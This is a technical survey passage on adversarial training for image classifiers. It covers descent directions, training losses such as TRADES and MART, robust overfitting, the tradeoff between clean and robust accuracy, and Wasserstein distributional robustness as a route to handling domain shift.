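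### When several perturbations tie

If several perturbations attain the maximum, φ has a kink and may have no gradient. The general form of Danskin's theorem still gives its rate of change along any direction h:

$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta\ \text{tied for worst}}\ h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

For φ to fall at a positive rate, the step must therefore lower the loss at every tied perturbation. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to a corollary by Mądry and colleagues, under which a step against the gradient at any one of these perturbations would be enough.

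The problem can arise with just two perturbations whose losses are tied. Suppose both losses are 1 and the parameter gradients are g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−2, 1).

| Step direction | Rate of change, first loss | Rate of change, second loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −g₁ = (−1, 0) | −1 | +2 | rises |
| −g₂ = (2, −1) | +2 | −5 | rises |
| Against the average gradient, (0.5, −0.5) | +0.5 | −1.5 | rises |
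| (−1, −3) | −1 | −1 | falls |

Reducing the learning rate does not help, because the loss rises along the first three directions however small the step. The loss falls fastest along (−1, −3), the direction opposite to 0.7g₁ + 0.3g₂ = (0.1, 0.3), which is the shortest weighted average of the two gradients. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states the version of the theorem for convex losses, in which the set of all such weighted averages replaces the gradient.

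The proof of the corollary wrongly concludes that because the worst-case loss rises along the gradient, it must fall in the opposite direction. This holds for a smooth function, but at a kink the loss can rise in both directions. Cevher, one of the co-authors, gives an example with a single parameter in the lecture slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Let the loss be θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so that the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives the same loss. If the search returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1 and the update moves θ below zero, away from the minimum.

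Near-ties are probably common, though exact ties may be rare. Cevher plots perturbations that a search found from different starting points, and they lie far apart but have similar losses. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their restarts and took it as evidence that PGD was reliable. A near-tie does less harm than an exact tie if the step is short enough. If the second loss in the table starts at 0.95 instead of 1, a step of length s along −g₁ changes the losses to 1 − s and 0.95 + 2s, which lowers the worst-case loss only when s is below 0.025. An update also averages over a batch of examples, so a bad choice for one example doesn't necessarily make the update bad.

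Latorre and colleagues proposed a corrected update, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that the set of tied perturbations can be infinite, and that DDi approximates the steepest direction for the whole set from a finite number of them. On CIFAR-10, DDi made robustness rise faster early in training in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a step that rescales a layer's values using batch averages). But ordinary PGD training did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues acknowledge that current theory can't explain why.

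### Whether training settles down

Even with a correct gradient, alternating between the search and the update may never reach a stable solution. This happens in the example with loss θδ if θ is restricted to the range from −1 to 1 and each step fully optimizes its own variable. If δ = 1, the update sets θ = −1. The search then switches to δ = −1, the update sets θ = 1, and the cycle repeats. The worst-case loss stays at 1, although θ = 0 would reduce it to zero.

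Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that this kind of alternation may fail to converge, even for a linear classifier on a simple data model with robust and non-robust features. Their setting has a unique stable solution, which is robust, but the alternation may not reach it. *AT-Field* (2026) reports that interactions between training samples in different batches can also cause gradient descent to cycle.

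Practical training takes small gradient steps instead of full best responses, which makes such swings less likely. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on perturbed training examples fall steadily on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Still, the optimisation is harder than in standard training. According to *Clarifying the Behavior and the Difficulty of Adversarial Training*, a multi-step attack can exponentially amplify the influence of examples whose gradients are already large, so a small share of the data may dominate the updates.

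### The main training losses

Several widely used methods keep the search but change the loss that the model minimises. One of them, TRADES, starts from a split of the robust error that also appears in Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{standard error} + \text{boundary error}$$

The boundary error is the share of examples that the model classifies correctly before perturbation but not after. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a standard error of 12.7% and a boundary error of 41.5% under 20-step PGD. With standard training, the same architecture had a standard error of 4.8% and a boundary error of 91.7%. Most of the robust network's errors under attack were therefore on images that it classified correctly without the perturbation.

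TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives each part of the error its own term:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities the model assigns to x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists are identical and grows as they differ more. The first term rewards correct answers on clean data. The second penalises any change in the prediction under perturbation, whether or not the prediction was right. A larger β makes the model more robust but less accurate on clean data. The search maximises the divergence, and it has to start from a random point because the divergence is at its minimum at δ = 0, where its gradient is zero.

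MART, introduced in 2020 by Yisen Wang and colleagues, pays more attention to examples that the model gets wrong even without a perturbation. With x′ for the perturbed input that PGD finds and p_y for the probability of the correct class, its loss is

$$-\ln p_y(x') - \ln\!\Big(1-\max_{k\ne y} p_k(x')\Big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the perturbed input. The second lowers the probability of the most likely wrong class. The third is a stability penalty like the one in TRADES, but its weight, 1 − p_y(x), is small for examples the model classifies correctly and confidently.

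A two-class calculation shows how differently the methods treat the same examples. Suppose every method finds the same perturbations, which lower the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.6 on example A and from 0.4 to 0.3 on example B.

| Training loss | Example A: right but unstable | Example B: wrong but stable |
|---|---|---|
| Plain min-max loss | 0.51 | 1.20 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 1.46 | 1.05 |
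| MART, λ = 5 | 1.13 | 2.48 |

TRADES gives the larger loss to the unstable example. The plain loss and MART give it to the example that the model gets wrong.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), proposed in 2020 by Dongxian Wu and colleagues, also perturbs the parameters:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{v}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta+v,\ x_i+\delta_i,\ y_i)$$

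Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) first searches for input perturbations, then shifts the parameters by a small change v in the direction that raises the batch loss. The same v is used for every example in the batch, and in each layer it may not exceed a small fraction of the size of that layer's weights. AWP computes the training gradient at the shifted parameters and applies the resulting update to the original ones. This favours solutions where the loss stays low when the parameters shift a little, and it usually requires one extra forward and backward pass. Sharpness-aware minimisation uses the same idea on clean examples. AWP can be added to any of the other losses.

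Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, retrained three of the methods on CIFAR-10 with a common network, WideResNet-28-10, and averaged three runs.

| Training loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 100-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain min-max loss | 87.49% | 54.37% | 50.96% |
| TRADES | 85.35% | 56.17% | 51.88% |
| MART | 82.78% | 57.47% | 50.89% |

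MART beats the plain loss by three points under PGD but not under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy is almost five points lower. TRADES still leads the plain loss by about one point under AutoAttack, with clean accuracy two points lower. The choice of loss seems to matter less than it appears to under PGD. On a smaller network, PreActResNet-18, Wang and colleagues list AWP at 81.11% clean and 50.09% robust accuracy, and the plain loss with averaged parameters at 83.50% and 49.89%.

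### Robust overfitting

In standard training, developers can often continue long after the model fits its training set without much harm to test accuracy. In 2020, Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter showed that in adversarial training, robust accuracy on the test set peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training set keeps rising. They called this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy fell about eight percentage points from its peak to the end of training. In the catastrophic overfitting of single-step training, by contrast, accuracy against PGD collapses on the training images too.

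Their remedy was early stopping, keeping the parameters from the point in training when robust accuracy on held-out data was highest. With this change alone, plain PGD training matched the gains reported for most later methods, including TRADES. Comparing a final model with an early-stopped one is therefore unfair, and researchers now usually report the best checkpoint. Wang and colleagues, for instance, select the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD.

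Researchers have proposed several compatible explanations. The most familiar is a shortage of data. The model has to fit a whole region around each image, which takes more capacity and leaves more room to memorise details that do not carry over to new images. Vilucchio and colleagues analysed a related question exactly for linear classifiers on Gaussian data. They found that when data are scarce, the choice of regularisation (a penalty that keeps the model simple) matters more as the radius grows. The best penalty for large perturbations tends to use the dual of the norm that defines the region, so an ℓ1 penalty on the weights suits an ℓ∞ ball. Early stopping also acts as a form of regularisation, which may be why it helps so much here.

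Wu and colleagues linked robust overfitting to the loss becoming more sensitive to small changes in the parameters. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) penalises this sensitivity and narrows the gap between training and test robustness. Averaging the parameters over the course of training probably helps for a similar reason.

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, instead blame the mismatch discussed in the previous section, where the search maximises cross-entropy although the goal is to find misclassifications. Their alternative, BETA, searches for the most damaging wrong class, and in the learning curves on Cevher's slides its robust test accuracy does not decline at the end. This supports their explanation, though the curves use 20-step PGD. Changing the search also changes which examples the model trains on, so the result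 doesn't show that the mismatch is the only cause.

### The loss of clean accuracy

Adversarially trained models usually do worse on clean data. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 95.2% clean accuracy after standard training and 87.3% after PGD training. A narrower network fell from 92.7% to 79.4%. Under a mild domain shift, the method therefore helps only if the gain in robustness exceeds this loss of several points. Researchers disagree about whether the loss is unavoidable.

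Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues made the best-known case that accuracy and robustness can conflict, by constructing a distribution on which they do. Each example has a label of +1 or −1 and one strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, say 3,000, each drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.055 times the label. A single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance, but their average gives the right label about 99.9% of the time. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.11 can shift the mean of every weak feature to −0.055 times the label, which makes the average almost always wrong. The same perturbation barely changes the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

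No classifier can have both 99% clean accuracy and high robust accuracy here. After the attack, most examples labelled +1 have a strong feature of +1 and weak features typical of −1. Unperturbed examples labelled −1 look exactly like this when their strong feature is wrong. The same holds with the signs swapped, and examples with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy must get at least four fifths of that 5% right, so it must get at least four fifths of the matching attacked examples wrong. Its robust accuracy therefore can't exceed 19%.

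The counting argument covers every classifier, although Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) describe this as a result about linear classifiers in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*. The argument's weak point is that it allows perturbations large enough to make the weak features of one class statistically identical to those of the other, so the correct answer on the perturbed input is in doubt. People can still label most perturbed CIFAR-10 images, which suggests that a classifier with both kinds of accuracy could exist for photographs.

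If so, the models may simply be too small. Preetum Nakkiran studied a problem in which, as Morris and colleagues summarise it, every linear classifier satisfies

$$\text{robust error} + (\text{standard error})^{\gamma} \ge 1 \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A linear classifier with almost no standard error on that problem must fail under almost every attack. Nakkiran blamed the simplicity of the classifiers and proposed that more complex ones could be both accurate and robust. Experiments by Mądry and colleagues fit this view. PGD training lowered the clean accuracy of their widened CIFAR-10 network by 7.9 points and that of the narrow one by 13.3. On MNIST, their smallest networks were accurate after standard training but predicted the same class for every digit after PGD training.

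Data may matter as much as model size. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues considered two classes that form Gaussian clouds in d dimensions. In certain settings, one labelled example is enough for good clean accuracy, but the number needed for good robust accuracy grows at least as fast as √d/log d. Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues also studied the conflict between clean and robust accuracy with finite data. On this account, a good robust classifier exists, but the training set is too small to identify it.

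Morris and colleagues give the strongest theoretical support so far for the view that the conflict is not inherent. They consider two-class problems and allow any classifier, however complicated. They bound how far the regions of the best robust classifier can be from those of the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error. The distance is at most a constant times √ε if the Bayes classifier's boundary may have corners, and at most a constant times ε if the boundary is smooth.

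A one-dimensional example shows where a shift of order ε comes from. Suppose that near x = 0 the density of class 0 is 1 − 3x and that of class 1 is 1 + x. The Bayes classifier switches from class 0 to class 1 at x = 0, where the densities are equal. Under attack, a threshold t misclassifies class-0 examples above t − ε and class-1 examples below t + ε. At the best threshold, the class-0 density at t − ε equals the class-1 density at t + ε, so 1 − 3(t − ε) = 1 + (t + ε), which gives t = ε/2. With ε = 0.1, the boundary moves by 0.05.

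An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order ε^(1/(d+2)). For the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 0.01, this is 0.9985, which is hardly a limit, while √ε is 0.1. The constants in the new bound still typically grow with the dimension, but only polynomially. With finite data, however, the guarantee requires on the order of ε^(−Cd) samples, with C between 1.5 and 3. For ε = 0.1 and just ten input dimensions, that is at least 10¹⁵. The theorem makes it less likely that robustness inherently requires a large loss of clean accuracy, but its guarantee does not extend to a training set of 50,000 images.

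*Robust Alignment* studies boundary samples, the training images that the model classifies correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual radius can flip. When Wang and colleagues reduced the perturbations of these images to that small radius, or removed them entirely, robust accuracy hardly changed. Suitably reduced perturbations also improved clean accuracy. Reducing or removing the perturbations of the other images severely damaged robustness. They concluded that full-strength perturbations of boundary samples mostly complicate the decision boundary without helping the model learn anything useful.

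The training method therefore uses weaker perturbations on boundary samples and adds a consistency term. To compute this term, it makes two augmented copies of an image, attacks both, and blends the attacked copies. The term trains the model to make its prediction on the blend match the same blend of its predictions on the two unattacked copies. This lets the model's internal response change gradually along a perturbation, as long as the label stays the same.

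On WideResNet-28-10, the basic version reached 87.54% clean accuracy and 51.76% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 87.49% and 50.96% for the plain loss. Built into a stronger existing method on PreActResNet-18, it reached 82.76% clean accuracy and 51.65% AutoAttack accuracy. The best previous method, judged by the harmonic mean of the two scores, which favours a balance between them, reached 82.27% and 50.75%. Improving both scores at once is evidence that current methods lose some clean accuracy unnecessarily. But each improvement is less than a point, and the gap to standard training is still many times larger.

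### More data, larger models

Scale has brought much larger gains than changes to the loss. Developers can get extra data by using an existing classifier to label unlabelled images, or by training an image generator on the original training set and having it produce millions of new labelled images. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) lists the accuracy of several CIFAR-10 models under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. A fast single-step model from 2020 has 43.21%, an AWP model with extra data from the same year has 60.04%, and a 2023 model has 71.07%.

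In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues published scaling laws for adversarial training, formulas that predict robust accuracy from model size, the amount of data and the quality of generated images. They found that earlier record-holding models had used computation inefficiently. Their own best model reached about 74%, but their formulas predicted that accuracy would rise slowly toward a ceiling near 90%, and that large further gains would take an impractical amount of computation. They also tested people on the attacked images and estimated that human accuracy has a similar ceiling, because some perturbations make an image look like something else. The correct label for such images does not stay the same throughout the region, as the training assumes, so 100% is not a sensible target even at this radius.

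Later in 2024, a method called MeanSparse reported still higher AutoAttack results.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, roughly 365 million parameters | about 94% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, roughly 200 million parameters | about 79% | 62.12% |

Later entries may have passed both figures. MeanSparse modifies a network after adversarial training by suppressing small deviations of its internal values from their averages. This can hide gradients, so these results should be tested with adaptive attacks as well as the standard test. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy is now close to what Mądry and colleagues got from standard training in 2017, which fits the view that too little data and capacity caused much of the earlier drop in clean accuracy. The boundary error is still about 18 points.

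### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the vulnerability that remains. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. Most of these images needn't look like anything to a person.

They estimate how many dimensions the set fills by drawing samples from it. Each sample starts as random noise, and gradient steps change the noise until the network is confident. From the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions, they compute the participation ratio:

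$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Variances of (1, 1, 0) give 2, because the samples spread equally in two directions. Variances of (10, 1, 1) give about 1.4, because one direction dominates.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean and 0% robust accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For natural images of a single class, it was about 10. Since volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, the network classifies exponentially more images as cats, for example, than people would. Salvatore and colleagues call this exponential misalignment. If the images the network classifies as cats nearly fill the space of images, a photograph of a dog is never far from one of them, and a small perturbation can make the network classify the dog as a cat.

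If the explanation is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets, and Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The most robust ones still had a ratio of around 250. Their samples mostly looked like noise, but recognisable horses, dogs and deer appeared in the few classes with the lowest dimensions. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, showed the same excess, and its sets for a string of random letters were about as large as those for real descriptions.

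The correlation is convincing, but it doesn't establish the direction of cause. A fragile network becomes confident after only a tiny change to the starting noise, so the samples keep nearly all the spread of that noise, and the ratio comes out close to 3,072. The measurement may therefore partly reflect the fragility it is meant to explain. In the toy model that links dimension to distance, a randomly placed ellipsoid stands in for the set, and its squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rises. A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, four times the longest perturbation that an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows. The toy model therefore explains why higher dimension brings other classes closer, but not why they come within reach of an attack.

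## From moved examples to shifted distributions

Adversarial training perturbs each example within a small region, while domain shift changes the whole distribution. Connecting the two requires a measure of distance between distributions, usually the Wasserstein distance. Under one version of this distance, adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst nearby distribution, so how much it helps with domain shift depends on which real shifts count as nearby.

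### Wasserstein distance

Think of a distribution as a pile of sand with a total mass of 1. A transport plan, written π, says how much mass goes from each point u of the first pile to each point v of the second. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_p(P,Q) = \Big(\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(u,v)\sim\pi}\,\|u-v\|^p\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad W_\infty(P,Q) = \inf_{\pi}\ \max_{(u,v)\ \text{in}\ \pi}\|u-v\|$$

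With p = 1, the cost is the average move. With p = 2, it is the root-mean-square move, which gives long moves more weight. With p = ∞, only the longest move counts.

Suppose P has half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and Q has half at 0.2 and half at 1.4. The optimal plan moves the mass at 0 to 0.2 and the mass at 1 to 1.4, distances of 0.2 and 0.4. This gives W₁ = 0.3, W₂ ≈ 0.316 and W∞ = 0.4. The crossed plan, which moves 0 to 1.4 and 1 to 0.2, has an average distance of 1.1.

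Other common measures, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compare the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same points. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) point out in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that these measures work well when the set of possible inputs stays the same, whereas a Wasserstein ball also contains distributions over inputs that never occurred in training. Domain shift usually introduces such inputs.

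Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the parameters that minimise the worst expected loss over all distributions within a set distance of the training distribution P:

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q:\,W(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\,[L(\theta,x,y)]$$

### Why the two objectives coincide

To keep labels fixed, let the distance between two labelled examples be ‖x − x′‖ if their labels agree and infinite if they differ. Then for any radius ε,

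$$\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[L(\theta,x,y)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The proof shows that neither side can be smaller than the other.

1. Move every example to the worst point in its own region. No move is longer than ε, so the resulting distribution lies in the ball, and its expected loss is the right-hand side. The left-hand side is therefore at least as large.
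2. Take any distribution Q in the ball. Some plan pairs each point of Q with an example of P that has the same label and lies within ε. The loss at the point of Q cannot exceed the highest loss in the region around its partner. Averaging over the pairs shows that the right-hand side is at least as large.

If P puts mass 1/n on each training example, the right-hand side is the adversarial training objective. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) credits the result to Staib and Jegelka and to Zhu and colleagues, and *Adversarial flows* (2024) proves it for more general spaces. According to *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025), work from 2022 also brought TRADES and MART into the same framework.

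*Better Safe Than Sorry* applies the equality to tampered training data. If someone has altered each training input by at most ε, the clean distribution lies within ε of the altered one, because the distance is symmetric. Adversarial training on the altered data therefore minimises an upper bound on the loss on clean data.

For domain shift, the equality gives the same upper bound on the loss as before, provided that inputs move by at most ε and keep their labels. This condition is strict because W∞ depends only on the longest move. If the background changes from a meadow to a beach in one cow photograph out of a thousand, W∞ is about as large as if it changes in all of them.

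### Budgets for the average move

With ten examples and a budget of 0.1, each example can move by up to 0.1 under W∞. Under W₁, the ten moves can total at most 1.0, so one example can move by 1.0 if the other nine stay put.

Suppose the classifier gets all ten right, and their distances from its decision boundary are 0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 and five times 0.50.

| Distance | Limit on the ten moves | Longest move for one whole example | Worst error rate |
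|---|---|---|---|
| W∞ | Each at most 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| W₂ | Squares add up to at most 0.1 | 0.32 | 34% |
| W₁ | Lengths add up to at most 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |

The W₁ budget is just enough to push the five nearest examples across the boundary. The W₂ budget is enough for three examples and part of the mass of a fourth, since a transport plan may split an example.

Average-cost balls therefore include shifts in which a few inputs change a lot, as when a camera occasionally fogs up. But all the examples share one perturbation budget, so the search for the worst case can no longer treat each example separately.

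### Charging for each move

Sinha and colleagues solved this problem by replacing the budget with a price. Let c(x′, x) be the cost of moving an input from x to x′, typically the squared distance, and let W_c be the lowest average cost of turning P into Q. With a price γ, the worst case becomes

$$\sup_{Q}\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[L]-\gamma W_c(Q,P)\big\}$$

Since W_c is a minimum over transport plans, subtracting it is the same as maximising over the plans. Each plan can choose a destination for every example independently, so the maximum of the average equals the average of the maxima:

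$$\mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\gamma(\theta,x,y)],\qquad \phi_\gamma(\theta,x,y)=\sup_{x'}\big\{L(\theta,x',y)-\gamma\,c(x',x)\big\}$$

The search again handles one example at a time, but without a fixed radius. A duality theorem recovers the version with a budget ρ by choosing the best price:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\gamma]\big\}$$

The difficulty of the inner problem depends on the penalty weight γ. Suppose that moving a one-dimensional input x by δ incurs a penalty of ½γδ², and that the loss near x is 1 + gδ + ½hδ², where g is the slope and h the curvature. The search then maximises gδ − ½(γ − h)δ². If γ is greater than h, this has a single peak at δ = g/(γ − h). With h = 3 and γ = 5, an example with slope 2 moves by 1 and one with slope 0.2 moves by 0.1. If γ is below 3, the loss grows faster than the penalty and there is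 no peak.

In general, γ must exceed the largest rate at which the input gradient can change. The inner problem is then strongly concave. It curves downward everywhere, so it has exactly one maximum, which gradient ascent finds quickly. Having a single maximum also rules out the ties that can break Danskin's theorem. Sinha and colleagues proved that training then approaches a stationary point at the usual rate for non-convex problems, 1/√T after T steps.

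The slope of a ReLU network jumps, so in general no finite γ is large enough to make the inner problem strongly concave. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend smooth activations. Even then, the required γ is hard to compute for a deep network. On MNIST, they set γ to about 0.37 and found the inner problem strongly concave for 98% of the training images.

The theory covers only small shifts because it requires a high penalty γ, which keeps the examples from moving far. With a lower γ, the method becomes a heuristic like PGD. In the paper's tests, it matched or beat other methods against imperceptible attacks but did worse against large ones.

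For the small shifts it does cover, the method comes with a certificate. With high probability, for the true distribution P₀ and every budget ρ,

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\text{sampling error}$$

The certificate limits the average loss on new data from any label-preserving distribution in the ball, not the loss on any one input. It is tightest when ρ equals the average transport cost of the moves found in training. The sampling error grows with the complexity of the model class. Sinha and colleagues concede that this error may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave it out of their plots. They cite domain shift as one motivation, but their image tests use attacks. Volpi and colleagues later used the same penalty in a data-augmentation method for unseen domains.

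### What distributional robustness costs

The conflict between clean and robust accuracy also arises for shifted distributions. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021) studied this conflict with unlimited data, so that a shortage of examples could not cause it. For linear regression with squared error and a W₂ ball of radius ε, they derived an exact formula:

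$$\text{worst-case error}=\Big(\sqrt{\text{standard error}}+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2\Big)^2$$

Suppose the true weights have length 1, the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, the noise has variance 1, and ε = 0.5. The true weights give a standard error of 1 and a worst-case error of (1 + 0.5)² = 2.25. However much data is available, shrinking the weights to 42% of their true length gives the lowest worst-case error, 1.87, but raises the standard error to 1.33.

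The conflict between the two errors disappears in one of Mehrabi and colleagues' classification problems, where two classes form round Gaussian clouds and moves are measured in the ℓ2 norm. The direction between the class centres then minimises both errors. The conflict returns with the ℓ∞ norm. In a third problem, they fitted two-layer networks with random first-layer weights to quadratic functions. Widening the networks from 250 to 1,000 units lowered both errors, but the conflict remained.

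A model is certain to incur its standard error, but its worst-case error matters only if the data shift in a harmful direction. A developer who expects a mild shift may reasonably prefer the model with the lower standard error.

### From a robust model to a bound on shifted data

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, made the most direct theoretical case that adversarial training helps with shifted ("out-of-distribution", or OOD) data. Their argument starts from a property of the finished model. A model is input-robust on a distribution P, with radius r and tolerance τ, if

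$$\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le r}\big|L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-L(\theta,x,y)\big|\Big]\le\tau$$

On average, no perturbation of size r changes the loss by more than τ in either direction. A low adversarial training loss implies this property.

Their first theorem uses the ℓ∞ norm. Assume that the loss lies between 0 and M, that inputs have d₀ values, and that no two inputs are more than D apart in the ℓ1 norm. If the model is input-robust on the n training examples with radius 2r and tolerance τ, then with probability at least 1 − q,

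$$\Big|\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(Q,P_0)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nL(\theta,x_i,y_i)\Big|\le\tau+M\sqrt{\frac{(2d_0)^{2D/r^2+1}\ln2+2\ln(1/q)}{n}}$$

The proof has four steps.

1. By the W∞ equality, the worst loss over shifted distributions equals the expected loss on fresh examples from P₀ after each has moved to its worst point within r.
2. Divide the input space into N cells so small that no two points in a cell differ by more than r in any value.
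3. A fresh example in the same cell as a training example is within r of it, and within 2r after the move. Input-robustness then limits the average difference in loss to τ.
4. The share of training examples in each cell differs from the cell's true probability. The square root bounds the total error from these differences, with (2d₀)^(2D/r²+1) as the estimate of N.

Unlike the certificate of Sinha and colleagues, this bound does not depend on the size of the network. But the number of cells takes its place. For CIFAR-10, d₀ is 3,072 and D can be just as large, the distance from an all-black to an all-white image. A model trained at the usual radius of 8/255 allows r = 4/255. Then 2D/r² is 24,969,600, and the estimate of N is

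$$6{,}144^{\,24{,}969{,}601}\approx10^{\,94.6\ \text{million}}$$

The loss never exceeds M, so the bound is informative only if the square root is below 1. That would require roughly as many training images as there are cells, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000.

Much of this number comes from loose counting. At r = 1, a single cell would hold every possible image, but the formula gives 6,144 to the power of 6,145. The exponent also changes if pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, although the scale should not affect the number of cells. The formula probably needs D² instead of D, which would make the estimate even larger.

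Even with a better count of cells, the theorem does not give a usable error estimate for images. Cutting each pixel's range into 64 intervals gives 64^3,072 cells, or about 10^5,549. If images varied along only ten dimensions, there would still be about 10^18 cells. The theorem does give a reason to expect robust models to do better on nearby distributions.

Yi and colleagues prove a similar result for W₂ balls, which requires the model to be robust out to a radius of 2r/τ. With a tolerance τ of 0.01, that is 200 times the radius r of the shift the bound covers. They note that the tolerance cannot be arbitrarily small, because the model would then have to give almost the same output for every input.

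They also show that adversarial training can produce an input-robust model. After T steps on n examples, the excess risk on shifted data (the expected loss above the lowest possible) is at most of order 1/√n + 1/T, ignoring logarithms. The constant in front of 1/√n contains the square root of the cell count. The proof makes four main assumptions:

- The gradients are bounded and change smoothly.
- Any point where the gradient of the adversarial objective is zero is a global minimum.
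- Some choice of parameters makes the worst-case training loss almost zero.
- The loss is strongly concave in the perturbation throughout the region.

The last assumption is the least plausible. The cross-entropy of a linear classifier is convex in the input, not concave, and the same is true of a ReLU network within each of its linear pieces. Yi and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for small perturbations, but shrinking the perturbations does not make a convex loss concave. In the method of Sinha and colleagues, the transport cost supplies the concavity, but plain adversarial training has no such term.

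### The experiments of Yi and colleagues

The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. Yi and colleagues trained ResNet34, a 34-layer image network, and tested it on CIFAR10-C and ImageNet-C, which are copies of standard test sets with 15 kinds of artificial corruption added. The training perturbations were small, with radii of 2/255 for ℓ∞ and about 0.17 (CIFAR-10) or 0.25 (ImageNet) for ℓ2.

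| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR10-C, strongest level | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet-C, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.82% | 57.75% | 74.01% | 14.97% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 94.93% | 71.00% | 73.66% | 36.26% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 93.48% | 73.78% | 68.36% | 33.38% |

The averages combine very different results for individual corruptions. On CIFAR10-C, ℓ∞ training raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 34.75% to 80.18%, but lowered it under fog from 67.03% to 41.00% and under reduced contrast from 36.83% to 16.10%. Yi and colleagues suspect that fog, brightness and contrast changes shrink the pixel values, making a fixed radius larger relative to them. In their tests, accuracy first rose and then fell as the radius grew, and the best radius was smaller for these three corruptions than for the others.

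These results do not test the theorem, because a training radius of 2/255 covers shifts of at most 1/255, and strong corruptions change pixels by far more than that. The gains more likely arise because adversarial training makes the model less sensitive in directions that noise and blur also affect.

The size of the gains is also uncertain. The ImageNet-C baseline of 15% is unusually low for a standard network of this kind. On CIFAR10-C, the advantage of adversarial training shrank from 13–16 points to 3–4 when Yi and colleagues enlarged the images to 224 × 224 pixels for a later experiment. Standard training without pre-training then reached 68.59%, while adversarial training reached 71.89% with ℓ2 and 72.54% with ℓ∞.

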